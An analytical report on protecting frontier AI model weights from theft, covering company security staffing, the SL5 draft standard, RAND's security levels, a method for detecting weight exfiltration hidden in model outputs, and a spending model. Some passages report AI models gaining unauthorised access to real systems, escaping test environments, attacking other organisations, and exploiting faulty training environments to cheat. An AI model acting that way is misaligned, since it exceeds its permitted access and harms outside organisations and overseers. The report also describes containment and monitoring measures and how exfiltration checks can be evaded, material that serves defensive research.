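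Chip prices also distort the ratio of security spending to capability spending. If Anthropic had signed long-term contracts for the computing it rented at short notice in the third quarter, it would probably have spent less on capabilities and had a better ratio, but its weights would have been just as easy to steal.

Other industries often measure security spending as a share of the IT budget. At its nine-month rate, Anthropic spends about $25 billion a year on computing, and the assumed security staff would cost 0.2 to 1.1 percent of that. A share that low would probably alarm a bank's regulators, but an AI company could spend a much smaller share than a bank and be just as secure. A bank's IT budget pays for many different systems that each need protecting, while an AI company's pays mainly for huge numbers of similar chips, and one set of controls can cover thousands of them.

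A defence contractor is a closer comparison in one respect, because it also has to keep its designs from foreign states. The share it spends on security would still be hard to apply to an AI developer, whose research budget, unlike a contractor's, goes mostly to renting chips.

Security spending can also be compared with attackers' budgets. On RAND's scale, leading state hackers can spend up to $10 million on a standard operation, and the most capable states can spend up to $1 billion on a top priority. The Frontier Model Forum has allocated about $10 million to AI security research since it was founded. Defenders don't have to match attackers' spending, because a good defence works against many attacks and a good design can protect many companies. But the comparison gives some reason to doubt that a few million dollars a year of outside research could produce defences against such states.

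It would be most useful to compare security spending with the cost of the protection the weights need. Whether a security budget is large enough depends on whether it covers that cost, regardless of how much is spent on capabilities. Few cost estimates are public. The main exception is Nevo's figure of tens of billions of dollars for full-scale SL5 data centres.

If the buildings cost $30 billion, for example, that would be about 80 times the five public sums combined. Grants near the present scale can therefore pay for designs, standards and prototypes but not for the buildings. For the AI companies, $30 billion would be a large but conceivable expense. It equals a little over 3 percent of Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments, and less than an eighth of the $256 billion that OpenAI added to its computing plan between February and July 2026.

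## Who does the work inside the AI companies?

Most of the people who guard model weights work for the companies that own them. AI companies have permanent security departments, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also moved many other engineers onto security for weeks or months at a time. Nearly all the work the companies describe is operations, which means running and repairing their own defences. They publish little research on weight security that another company could use.

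Anthropic's security work is the best documented. The company has described it in policies, blog posts and a stock market filing, and its chief executive has written about it at length. But the company usually announces this work together with measures for other purposes, so the numbers for security have to be separated out.

### Anthropic before 2026

Anthropic's early promises were mostly about procedures. In 2023, its *Frontier Model Security* described two-party controls, which stop any employee from taking a sensitive action alone, and two published standards for building software securely. The company also wanted AI developers to exchange information about attackers with government agencies, as banks and other critical industries do.

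In an October 2024 version of its responsible scaling policy (its rules for adding safeguards as models become more capable), Anthropic promised an in-house security team, an executive risk council and regular searches of its offices for hidden surveillance devices. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported in spring 2025 that the company had set up the team and the council. In October 2026, US agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder, the kind of device those searches look for, in one of OpenAI's executive conference rooms.

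The spring 2025 update made some further protections conditional on what a model can do. For example, Anthropic would add security before releasing a model that could help a moderately resourced state develop chemical or biological weapons, or one that could fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company. This avoids spending on protection that a weak model doesn't need, but the company has to notice in time that a model is about to reach one of these thresholds, and have enough people available to do the work.

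### The April 2026 effort

A year later, Anthropic's security team was too small for the job the company had set itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in early April, the team began directing a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new Mythos model was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its staff were using AI agents on a scale that older monitoring methods couldn't handle, and it was adding infrastructure very quickly.

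Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also temporarily left pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

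If the 150 engineers each spent three months on this, they contributed about 38 years of work. Anthropic hasn't published how they divided their time, but if a third of it went to security, that would be 12 or 13 years. Chaver's count implied that the people working on theft of weights and algorithms do 10 to 20 years of work annually. So one temporary reassignment at one company may have supplied about as much labour as that count found in the whole field in a year, not counting the researchers.

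The two kinds of labour aren't interchangeable, since a product engineer who can move an old service onto a safer network can't necessarily design a chip that keeps weights encrypted. But much of what Anthropic needed was work that product engineers can do. It retired old configurations and shared services, made internal services verify each other's identity, and cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Specialists can write the rules for such changes, but the engineers who run a service are usually the ones who can change it without breaking it.

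The reassignment was also large compared with the permanent department, since 150 people is close to the middle of the earlier estimate of that department's size, 53 to 265. A count of permanent security staff would therefore have missed a large part of the work in April but been much more accurate by July.

### The delayed training run

The next big reassignment came in the autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei presented voluntary measures as first steps towards the legislation he wants for frontier AI. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). According to Mathur, it was now moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders.

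These moves took people directly from capability research, while the April effort drew mostly on product teams. They also covered four kinds of work, only one of which is security. If 150 people were divided evenly among the four, about 38 would have gone to security, and some of those would have protected things other than weights. The real division could be very different, but the headline figure of more than 100 can't be taken as the number of people working on weight security.

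The delay to the next model, from November to January, is easier to connect to theft. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share filing of 26 October attributed a delay to the risk of theft of weights and intellectual property. Amodei's essay added alignment as a second purpose. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, by a software commentator, treats the two announcements as one delay, and the dates fit, since the company filed shortly before training was due to start.

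If they are the same delay, protecting the weights was probably the original reason, and alignment either became a second reason later or had been less relevant to investors. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. He also called six weeks substantial, because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Capability work didn't stop, however. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research and development continued inside the company.

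Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't audit the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training starts. That is a fair point about the delay's length, but Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a share filing carries legal risk. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. They could check the schedule if Anthropic let them see it, but it would be more difficult to judge whether six weeks of work made the weights harder to steal.

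The Associated Press story *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WSOC-TV, reports that the company will extend the delay beyond six weeks if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

### Which measures protect weights?

Anthropic's announcements mix weight security with containment and alignment, which overlap with it. Containment keeps the model from escaping or attacking other systems, and alignment makes it less likely to try. The next table sorts the main measures by what they would achieve, but only approximately, because Anthropic often gave several reasons for one measure.

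| Measure | When | Weight security | Containment | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people and programs with standing access to weights | From April | Yes | Partly | No |
| Computing clusters that block outgoing traffic by default | From April | Yes | Yes | No |
| A month-long freeze on changes to reinforcement learning environments, to find and repair faulty ones | April | No | No | Yes |
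| Software that detects and blocks a model's attempts to leave a test environment | August | Little | Yes | No |
| Highly restricted clusters for the most sensitive models | November | Yes | Probably | No |
| Repair of more than 18,000 internal security issues | Announced in November | Partly | Partly | No |
| A 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps to build its successor | Announced in November | No | No | Indirectly |

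Weight security overlaps with containment. A thief who has broken into a cluster and a model trying to copy itself both need to send a lot of data out, so blocking outgoing traffic hinders both. Anthropic cites theft by people, escapes by its own models and attacks by other people's models as reasons for hardening its systems.

The two jobs differ most where a trusted person is involved. A stronger test environment for the model does not stop an engineer with permission to open the weights from copying them, because the engineer is already outside it. Protection against insiders depends on measures such as two-party controls and on checking job applicants, since people may apply under false identities to get at company secrets. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* includes such applications among the threats the company described to investors.

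The alignment work in April is easy to confuse with the security effort because the two ran at the same time, but it did not make the model weights harder to steal. For about a month, Anthropic froze its training environments (the tasks on which a model practises and earns rewards) and flagged more than 10 percent of them for faults such as letting the model cheat. Like the security effort, this took up engineers' time and interrupted normal work.

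Incidents during testing led Anthropic to put more effort into containment in the summer. On 30 July, the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests in an outside company's environment. It concedes that its spring effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Anthropic paused external hacking tests of unreleased models, moved its own riskiest tests to stronger isolation and built the detection software in the table. A total for "security" in 2026 would include all of this work, although the incidents did not involve Anthropic's own defences against intruders.

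### OpenAI's promises and staff

OpenAI also turned towards containment in the summer, after its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Its formal promises already allowed security work to delay research. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before release for any model whose dangerous abilities reach the "High" threshold. If a model reaches the higher threshold, "Critical", it needs them during development as well. The second rule is more useful against theft, because the weights are worth stealing long before customers can use the model.

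In August 2026 OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking ability. It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter requirements for research environments took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring added 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covered. This monitoring is meant to catch models that misbehave, and it would catch a human thief mainly if the thief worked through a monitored model.

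The best information on staff comes from a Reuters investigation, which NDTV published as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that in August Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, had reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure. Without the total number of production engineers, this is hard to compare with Anthropic's 150. The reassignment suggests that OpenAI, too, relied on engineers from outside its security department when it needed to strengthen its defences quickly.

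Dane Stuckey, who joined as chief information security officer in October 2024, leads OpenAI's permanent security department. OpenAI employees told the New York Times that Stuckey and the company's president, Greg Brockman, made many of the day-to-day decisions on security. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved. The article, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), also reports that months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees warned top executives that new models were poorly monitored during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible, and the company added no protections.

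OpenAI seems to have protected its weights more carefully than its methods. Five people familiar with its practices told Reuters that most of its code was in one shared repository, so anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one doesn't contain the weights. In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI got into the shared repository after breaking into employees' ChatGPT accounts. An intruder with the same access might have learned a good deal about how OpenAI builds models without getting the weights needed to run one.

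By November, OpenAI had changed its research systems considerably. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes frontier training with no live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, while teams of the company's strongest models try to break out. The post presents these measures as ways to contain models, but cutting a whole cluster off from the internet also closes an obvious route for stealing weights, so OpenAI probably improved its weight security too.

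OpenAI has also brought in outsiders to test its defences. In a post of 2 November, OpenAI announced another internal "security sprint" with Cathedral Systems, a start-up whose researchers will use OpenAI's own models against its systems. Cathedral had said only days earlier that it had hacked into Anthropic and reached internal discussions of sensitive model details. (Anthropic described the accessed data as business contacts and basic account records.)

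### Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI promised to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased model weights. The promise sets no minimum for staff, spending or level of protection, so almost any security programme would satisfy it.

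Some of the companies' own policies were more specific. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended higher levels on RAND's scale for models with more dangerous abilities. In 2025 Meta said it would restrict any model with the gravest risks to a small number of experts and protect it from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI aimed to stop a motivated thief who wasn't working for a state, which leaves out the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop. But a company's target doesn't show how many people are working towards it.

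Leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have published the weights of many of their best models. They have no reason to guard those weights, although they still have unreleased models and training methods to protect. A small weight security team at such a company would be less worrying than a team of the same size at Anthropic or OpenAI. The same was true of Meta when it was publishing its Llama models.

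Google and Meta have both disclosed that their models got out of test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. Containment therefore competes for their security staff's time, as it does at Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The security staff of cloud companies

Google, Microsoft and Amazon are harder to compare with the rest because they also run cloud services, so their security staff protect data centres, networks and hardware for millions of customers. An AI model stored in their data centres benefits from security guards, specialists who watch for foreign hackers, and engineers who can design secure servers. A young AI company couldn't easily build any of this itself.

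As a customer, Anthropic gets some of the same benefit. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company planned to spend $111 billion on computing from Google, $110 billion on computing from Amazon and $31 billion on computing from Microsoft. Wherever Anthropic runs a model on rented chips, the provider's employees help protect the weights.

Companies would do nearly all of this work even if nobody wanted to steal weights. Google, for example, would still need guards and network engineers. Leaving them out of the count makes Google DeepMind look poorly protected, but including all of them would make it look as if Google had thousands of people on weight security. Nobody has published what share of cloud companies' security work benefits frontier weights. If a company had 5,000 security employees and the share were 1%, that would be 50 full-time equivalents,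 more than Chaver's whole count for theft, but at 0.1% it would be only five.

General security staff also can't do the whole job. The provider can protect the building and the hardware, but it can't stop the AI company from letting too many of its own employees open the weights. Employees can misuse their access. In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China.

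Anthropic also agreed to rent chips from two smaller companies, Nscale and Lambda. If it runs the same model at five companies, all five have to keep the weights safe, because a thief can choose the weakest. Each new provider would add people protecting the model but might also make it easier to steal.

### Mostly operations, little research

A company's own security staff mostly have to keep today's systems safe. They apply software updates, set up known types of access control on clusters, review who has access, investigate alarms and respond to break-ins. This operational work differs from security research, which means testing whether unproven protections work or developing new ones, such as a tamper-resistant module that can hold frontier weights and still run them at full speed.

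By this distinction, nearly everything Anthropic listed for April was operations. Blocking outgoing traffic, removing unneeded access and retiring old services are established practices. OpenAI's list is similar. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) mentions network isolation, updates and access controls among the practices the company continues to invest in.

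This work is still valuable. Thieves often get in through an old server or a carelessly granted permission, and the core measures of SL3 are mostly known practices done thoroughly. But operations at one company protect only that company and its customers, and they don't produce the new hardware needed for SL4 and SL5. The schedules of 2026 were also much too short to develop such hardware. Engineers can move a training run to a more restricted cluster in six weeks, but designing, manufacturing and testing a new chip takes much longer.

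Most of the research that the companies publish under the heading of security is on subjects other than protecting model weights. In August and September 2026, OpenAI added posts to its security news page on a campaign to distil its models, on help for people who defend critical infrastructure, on safeguards for Astra and on the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's August post on its security and alignment efforts describes in detail an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 80 faulty environments to see whether it would learn to misbehave, but gives each of the company's main defences against intruders a single line. The need to keep defences secret explains part of this imbalance.

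The companies come closest to new security research when they use AI for defence. At OpenAI, AI systems sort almost all security alerts before a human analyst sees them, and models search the company's systems for ways in. Anthropic is using Claude to write replacements for software it used to get from other companies, so that it depends less on code it doesn't control. Brockman has asked AI companies, security firms and others to share the fixes and methods they develop. If they do, some of this internal work could help protect other companies' weights.

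AI also makes the ratio of researchers to security staff a less informative measure of how much work each side does. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, and a company could then greatly increase its defences without hiring anyone. Capability research is becoming automated as well. The division of computing power between security and capability research would be a better measure, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes it.

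## Who does the work outside the companies?

Outside the AI companies, a few research institutes, some small technical groups, academics and government agencies work on weight security. They have produced plenty of advice and, in 2026, several draft standards, but much less technology that a company could install.

Chaver describes how a protection goes from idea to use. A research institute defines a problem, such as keeping weights from the best state hackers, and proposes a strategy. A technical group turns the strategy into something that works. Companies then buy it, adopt it as part of an industry standard or open-source software, or use it because a regulator requires it. Chaver considers the institutes the most mature part of this process and the technical groups the least developed.

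Chaver gives one example of a think tank's idea that a company went on to develop. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was the first to promote a method for verifying an AI chip's location. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan later mentioned the idea, and Nvidia developed it as a feature. It helped that Nvidia designs the chips and could take the idea to customers itself. No single organisation can deliver an SL5 data centre, which needs chip makers, builders, vetting specialists and an AI company willing to work inside it.

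### Institutes that define the problem

RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology, which Nevo directs and philanthropists help to fund, has done the most to define the problem. According to Chaver, the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all draw on the center's 2024 study. The study gave the companies a scale for describing protection, but they still had to build the protection themselves.

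The centre's 2026 report, *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, lists 262 controls against the 31 attack methods it considers most feasible for organised criminals and insiders. The 2024 study had 167 measures for all five levels. RAND expects that a company could implement the new list in stages over six to 12 months, which is consistent with its earlier estimate of a year for the most urgent measures.

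The centre's work on algorithmic secrets extends the scale to methods, which are harder to protect than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal a company's methods and define five levels of protection, one for each class of attacker. A company can choose level 4 for its weights, for example, and level 2 for its methods. The experts they consulted thought that even the weakest attackers could exploit people and careless procedures, for instance by listening to an employee who says too much at a conference. The main defence is therefore compartmentalisation, giving each person and computer only part of the knowledge. At the upper levels, this would interfere with researchers' daily work more than guarding the weights would, because it would limit what colleagues can tell each other.

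Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also note that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who stole two years of progress could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing. That is an upper limit on the benefit of theft, because researchers published many of those improvements.

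RAND argues that companies could already use proven technology to build its design for running trained models at SL5, the top of its scale. The design is very restrictive, with little connection to the outside world, fixed software and few people allowed into the building. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company could hardly develop its next model there, because researchers constantly change their software. RAND also asks others to begin the detailed design and prototyping, so the project now depends on the thin middle of Chaver's chain.

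Other think tanks work at this stage too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* looks for gaps in existing rules. Conventional defences concentrate on traffic entering and leaving a data centre, but a training cluster also moves an enormous amount of data between the machines inside. The foundation suggests adapting SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as RAND's SL3 list and the SL5 Task Force's standard already do. Security departments and government contractors know the catalogue well, so the shared format should make adoption easier. However, it doesn't supply missing technology, so a control that requires a tamper-resistant chip can't be implemented until someone makes the chip.

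### Companies that sell protection

Chaver cites Irregular as an example of a start-up that intends to develop and sell the missing technology. Irregular is also unusually close to the people who write the standards. Its *Securing AI Model Weights* notes that the company's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's 2024 study. Irregular's chief technology officer and Lahav's chief of staff contributed to the SL5 Standard.

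This is a conflict of interest, because Irregular sells security testing to the companies these standards are for, and stricter standards would increase demand for that testing. The conflict doesn't show that the standards are wrong. RAND interviewed many experts who had nothing to sell, and its study didn't tell companies which level to reach. Irregular's contacts are also useful, because Chaver thinks an outside group's success depends heavily on whether AI companies can easily adopt what it builds. But an assessment from someone with no security services to sell would be better evidence of how much protection a company needs.

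OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, addresses a different commercial problem. AI companies increasingly have customers who want to run a model on their own servers, and once the weights are there, the developer has only a contract to protect them. In September 2026, OPAQUE released an open standard called Weight Custody Manifest, which keeps the weights encrypted until the customer's hardware proves that it meets the developer's conditions. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) explains the procedure:

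1. The program that wants to run the model asks a separate service, the key broker, for a single-use challenge.
2. The processor, and where necessary the AI chip, signs a statement that ties the challenge to the exact software running on it.
3. The broker checks the signatures and makes sure that they are recent and that nobody has revoked them.
4. If everything matches, the broker sends a decryption key that only this program can open. Otherwise it sends nothing.

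OPAQUE says it has run this exchange on an Nvidia H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers. The public version's 91 tests are weaker evidence, because they use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the AI chip. The scheme also fails if an attacker has physically extracted a signing key from the hardware, because the broker can't distinguish the thief's signature from a genuine one. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on such chips, as OPAQUE acknowledges. Its standard could make theft by a customer much harder, but a state with a laboratory would be more difficult to stop.

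OPAQUE's choice of problem fits Chaver's warning about the gap between what customers want now and SL5. A start-up has to sell something this year, and developers will pay to keep control of weights they send to customers. Chaver therefore also suggests nonprofit developers that release their technology to everyone, and consultancies that build a prototype to someone else's specification. All of these groups would need engineers who understand AI systems from the chips up, and testers who can attack as well as a state can. Few people outside governments have experience with attacks at that level.

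### The SL5 Task Force

The SL5 Task Force began in March 2025 at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American nonprofit. Thiergart counted about 40 participants that May. IST later described the group as having about 50, and IST's *2025 Annual Report* gives a figure of more than 100 by the end of the year. The participants include security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators.

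Most of these people have other jobs. The institute's web page lists a team of six, and the same six wrote the task force's standard. One of them, Philip Reiner, also runs the institute. Counting every contributor would also exaggerate the outside effort, because the contributors include Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and OpenAI's chief information security officer, whose main work is inside the companies.

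The task force has since moved towards building prototypes. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes Thiergart as chief executive of Security Level 5, a technical lab that Thiergart founded after working at the institute. The lab is prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier AI companies. It is recruiting engineers to test the physical defences and to measure how much researchers are slowed down by an air gap, which completely separates a network from the outside. Those measurements could matter as much as the defences, because companies won't switch to a system that stops their research.

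The Intelligence Security Lab seems to be attempting something similar, though *Securing AI from exfiltration*, by multipliercg, describes it only as working on highly secure clusters. In the same post, multipliercg recruits people for a leadership incubator and suggests a project on new network protocols for servers that run models, and so evidently thinks there is room for more groups.

### What the SL5 Standard requires

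The task force finished a first version of its standard by the end of 2025 and published it as a preliminary draft dated March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out 43 controls for an AI company close to automating its own research. Such a company would get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so the draft can require a network with no outside connections.

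| Area | Main requirements | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Network | No link to any outside network; weights in separate enclaves that run only approved software | Enclaves can't connect to each other directly, which may rule out training one model at several sites |
| Buildings | Sealed rooms with no wireless devices and, where safety codes allow, no windows; shielding against stray radio signals; double-door entrances | Builders can't easily add these later |
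| Chips | Memory closed to the computer that controls the chip; encrypted links between chips; protection against physical tampering | Chip makers need years of notice |
| Staff | Five tiers of vetting; two people present at all times in the most sensitive areas | Private background checks may be too weak against states |
| Suppliers and data | Inspection of hardware; screening of all outside data for hidden attacks on the model | Nobody can yet detect such attacks reliably |

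The design centres on the enclaves. Any system that needs the weights to train or run the model operates inside one. Researchers can't write and run code there interactively, and have to test and sign it first. Experiments that don't need the weights run elsewhere on the closed network, under looser rules.

Hardware also limits how much data can leave an enclave. For example, if the weights took up 2 terabytes and the hardware let out 5 gigabytes a day, copying them would take 400 days, even if the thief had broken every other defence and nobody had noticed. The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the output researchers need. To save capacity, a company could remove the model's working notes from its answers before they leave. The draft doesn't say how low the limit should be, because that depends on the size of the model and the attacker.

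Thiergart and colleagues began with buildings, hardware and staff because these take longest to prepare. They want a company to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, at some point in 2028 or 2029. A company can install software in that time but not construct a shielded building. Some of its server racks would have to weaken radio signals about ten-billion-fold, so that nobody nearby could pick up information from the equipment's emissions.

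Chipmakers need even more notice, because they have to include security features before they finalise a chip's design. A company that waits until it needs SL5 to ask for better features will be too late for that generation of chips. Existing products fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory protection depends partly on a separate processor, and Nvidia doesn't promise protection against physical attacks.

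Staff vetting is slow for other reasons. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart argued that US government clearances take too long for the AI industry and that companies can't rely on American citizens alone, since many of their technical staff are foreign. The draft therefore proposes a private system. Employees would fill in a disclosure form modelled on the government's, those in the upper tiers would also be interviewed, and only people in the top tier could enter the most sensitive areas without an escort. Thiergart and colleagues admit that private checks are limited and that companies may need the government's help.

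Another weakness, which the draft lists among its open questions, is that a company's own security chief would certify that its buildings comply. A manager under pressure to start a training run has more reason to be lenient than an outside inspector would. The draft is also far from complete, because it covers only the slow items and leaves most of the ordinary controls for later versions.

### An academic defence, step by step

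The SL5 Standard protects weights partly by cutting them off from the public, but AI companies earn their money from servers that hold the weights and answer customers' questions. These servers send out large amounts of data every day, so a thief who controlled one could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect this.

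They rely on the way language models write. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one using a random number generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who has the model, the customer's question and the seed can therefore repeat the process and get almost the same answer. If a thief changes the words to carry hidden data, the output departs from that answer.

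The check works like this:

1. The ordinary server writes its answer using a known seed.
2. A second server, isolated from the first, receives the question and the answer and calculates which tokens the model should have picked. It can process the whole answer at once, which typically gives three to ten times the throughput of writing it token by token.
3. The second server allows for small rounding differences between computers, which sometimes lead an honest server to pick another token. It scores each token by how plausible it is given those differences.
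4. If a token is too implausible, the system raises an alarm.

The thief can still hide data in the few places where more than one token would pass, but this is much slower. In tests on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues cut the share of the output that could carry stolen data to less than 0.5 percent. If a company sent out a terabyte a day, a thief could hide less than 5 gigabytes of stolen data in it. Stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one, and by then the company would probably have a better model.

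The rate of false alarms is less clear, because the abstract puts it below 1 percent and the introduction puts it at 0.01 percent. A million checks would produce up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and 100 at the second. The tests used models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, which are small by frontier standards. The method does not protect against a thief who leaves with a disk, and it fails if the thief also controls the second server.

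Rinberg and colleagues see the method mainly as a way to get from SL3 to SL4. It is more likely to be adopted than most academic work, partly because Keri Warr, a co-author, works at Anthropic. The same check also finds ordinary software faults, so a company would have a reason to run it even if nobody tried to steal its weights.

Other academics have studied what happens when some defences fail. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that thieves could compress weights much more than companies normally do, which would shorten those 200 days. It also found that adding hidden watermarks is an effective way to trace a stolen copy and takes few resources. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) scrambles the arrangement of weights in a chip's memory, so that someone who copies the raw memory will struggle to reassemble the model.

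### What governments do

Much of what governments publicly do on AI security is testing what models can do, which is separate from protecting their weights. For example, National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that lets the director of the US National Security Agency designate models as "covered frontier models" based on their hacking ability. The order also provides for developers to give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, objects that the White House is keeping the framework for this process secret. Such testing can show which models would be most dangerous if stolen, but it doesn't measure how hard they would be to steal.

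In 2024, the NSA's AI Security Center also published guidance with allied agencies for organisations that run AI systems, which included advice to isolate the storage that holds the weights. Thiergart and colleagues note that the NSA certifies encryption devices to a higher standard than the one in their draft, but only the government and its contractors can get these devices.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has a clearer public role in protecting weights. The draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, July 2026) compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and recommends basic protections. Guo works in NIST's computer security division and Tomlinson at CAISI. The draft covers all of a data centre's computing systems, so its recommendations would protect more than weights. Washington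 Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reports that CAISI is also helping NIST adapt its catalogue of controls to different kinds of AI system.

Britain's AI Security Institute is best known for testing models. It built a complex simulated network to measure their hacking skills, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved it. Like the NSA's designation, such testing helps to show which weights need the most protection.

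Governments can also help with adoption, the last step in Chaver's chain. In January 2026, Chaver found few technical standards that were ready for legislators to use. By September, the SL5 Task Force, NIST, RAND and OPAQUE had each published something closer to such a standard. NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, but Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* (2026), an analysis for companies that may have to comply, points out that earlier NIST publications became requirements for government contractors. If the same happens here, AI companies that sell to the US government may have to follow the new guidance. But Guo and Tomlinson leave buildings, staff and supply chains to a separate initiative, and the SL5 Task Force thinks companies need to start with those areas.

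## Why would a company spend less on security than the public would want?

NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, so each AI company still decides how much to spend on security. If a hostile state stole a model and used it to attack hospitals and power grids, the company might lose some business, but most of the harm would fall on the people who depend on those services. Economists call this an externality, an effect of a decision on people who didn't make it. A company that counts only its own losses will protect its weights less than the public would want.

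The gap between what a company spends on security and what the public would want depends partly on who the thief is. Stealing weights means copying them, so the company can go on selling its model. It suffers mainly if the thief competes for its customers or if news of the theft damages its reputation. A criminal who sold copies to competitors could therefore hurt the company badly, while an intelligence agency that used the model in secret might barely affect the company but seriously harm the public. So companies may have the least incentive to defend against states, the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop.

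Other AI companies would also bear some of the harm from a theft. Anthropic warned investors that a serious safety incident involving any company's frontier AI could cause a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A theft from Anthropic could hurt OpenAI in this way, but Anthropic has no financial reason to consider OpenAI's losses when deciding how much to spend on security.

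### A model of how much to spend

The externality argument gives the direction of the error but not its size. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, offer a way to calculate it. Their model has one company, one set of information to protect and one decision, which is how much to spend. It uses four quantities:

- v, the vulnerability, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra on security.
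- L, the potential loss, is the damage from a breach multiplied by the probability that someone attempts one.
- z is the extra spending on security.
- S(z, v) is the probability that an attack succeeds after the company has spent z.

Without extra spending, the company expects to lose vL. Spending z reduces this to S(z, v)L, so the net benefit is:

[v − S(z, v)]L − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that more spending always lowers the breach probability, but that each dollar achieves less than the one before. The company should then keep spending until the next dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. In mathematical terms, the best amount, z*, satisfies:

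−S′(z*, v)L = 1

Here S′ is the rate at which the breach probability changes as spending rises. The harm from a theft enters this equation only through L. A company would count only its own loss in L, while the public would count everyone's, and a larger L always gives a larger z*.

To calculate the best amount to spend, we also need a curve that relates spending to risk. Gordon and Loeb studied two families of curves, one of which includes S = v/(αz + 1), where α measures how effective the spending is. For this curve, the best amount is z* = (√(vαL) − 1)/α.

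### An example with invented numbers

Suppose someone is certain to attack, and the probability of a breach is 0.5/(z + 1), where z is extra security spending in units of $10 million. With no extra spending, the attack has a 50 percent chance of success. Spending $10 million cuts this to 25 percent, and spending $90 million cuts it to 5 percent. These inputs and the losses below are invented, because nobody has published real ones for a frontier AI company.

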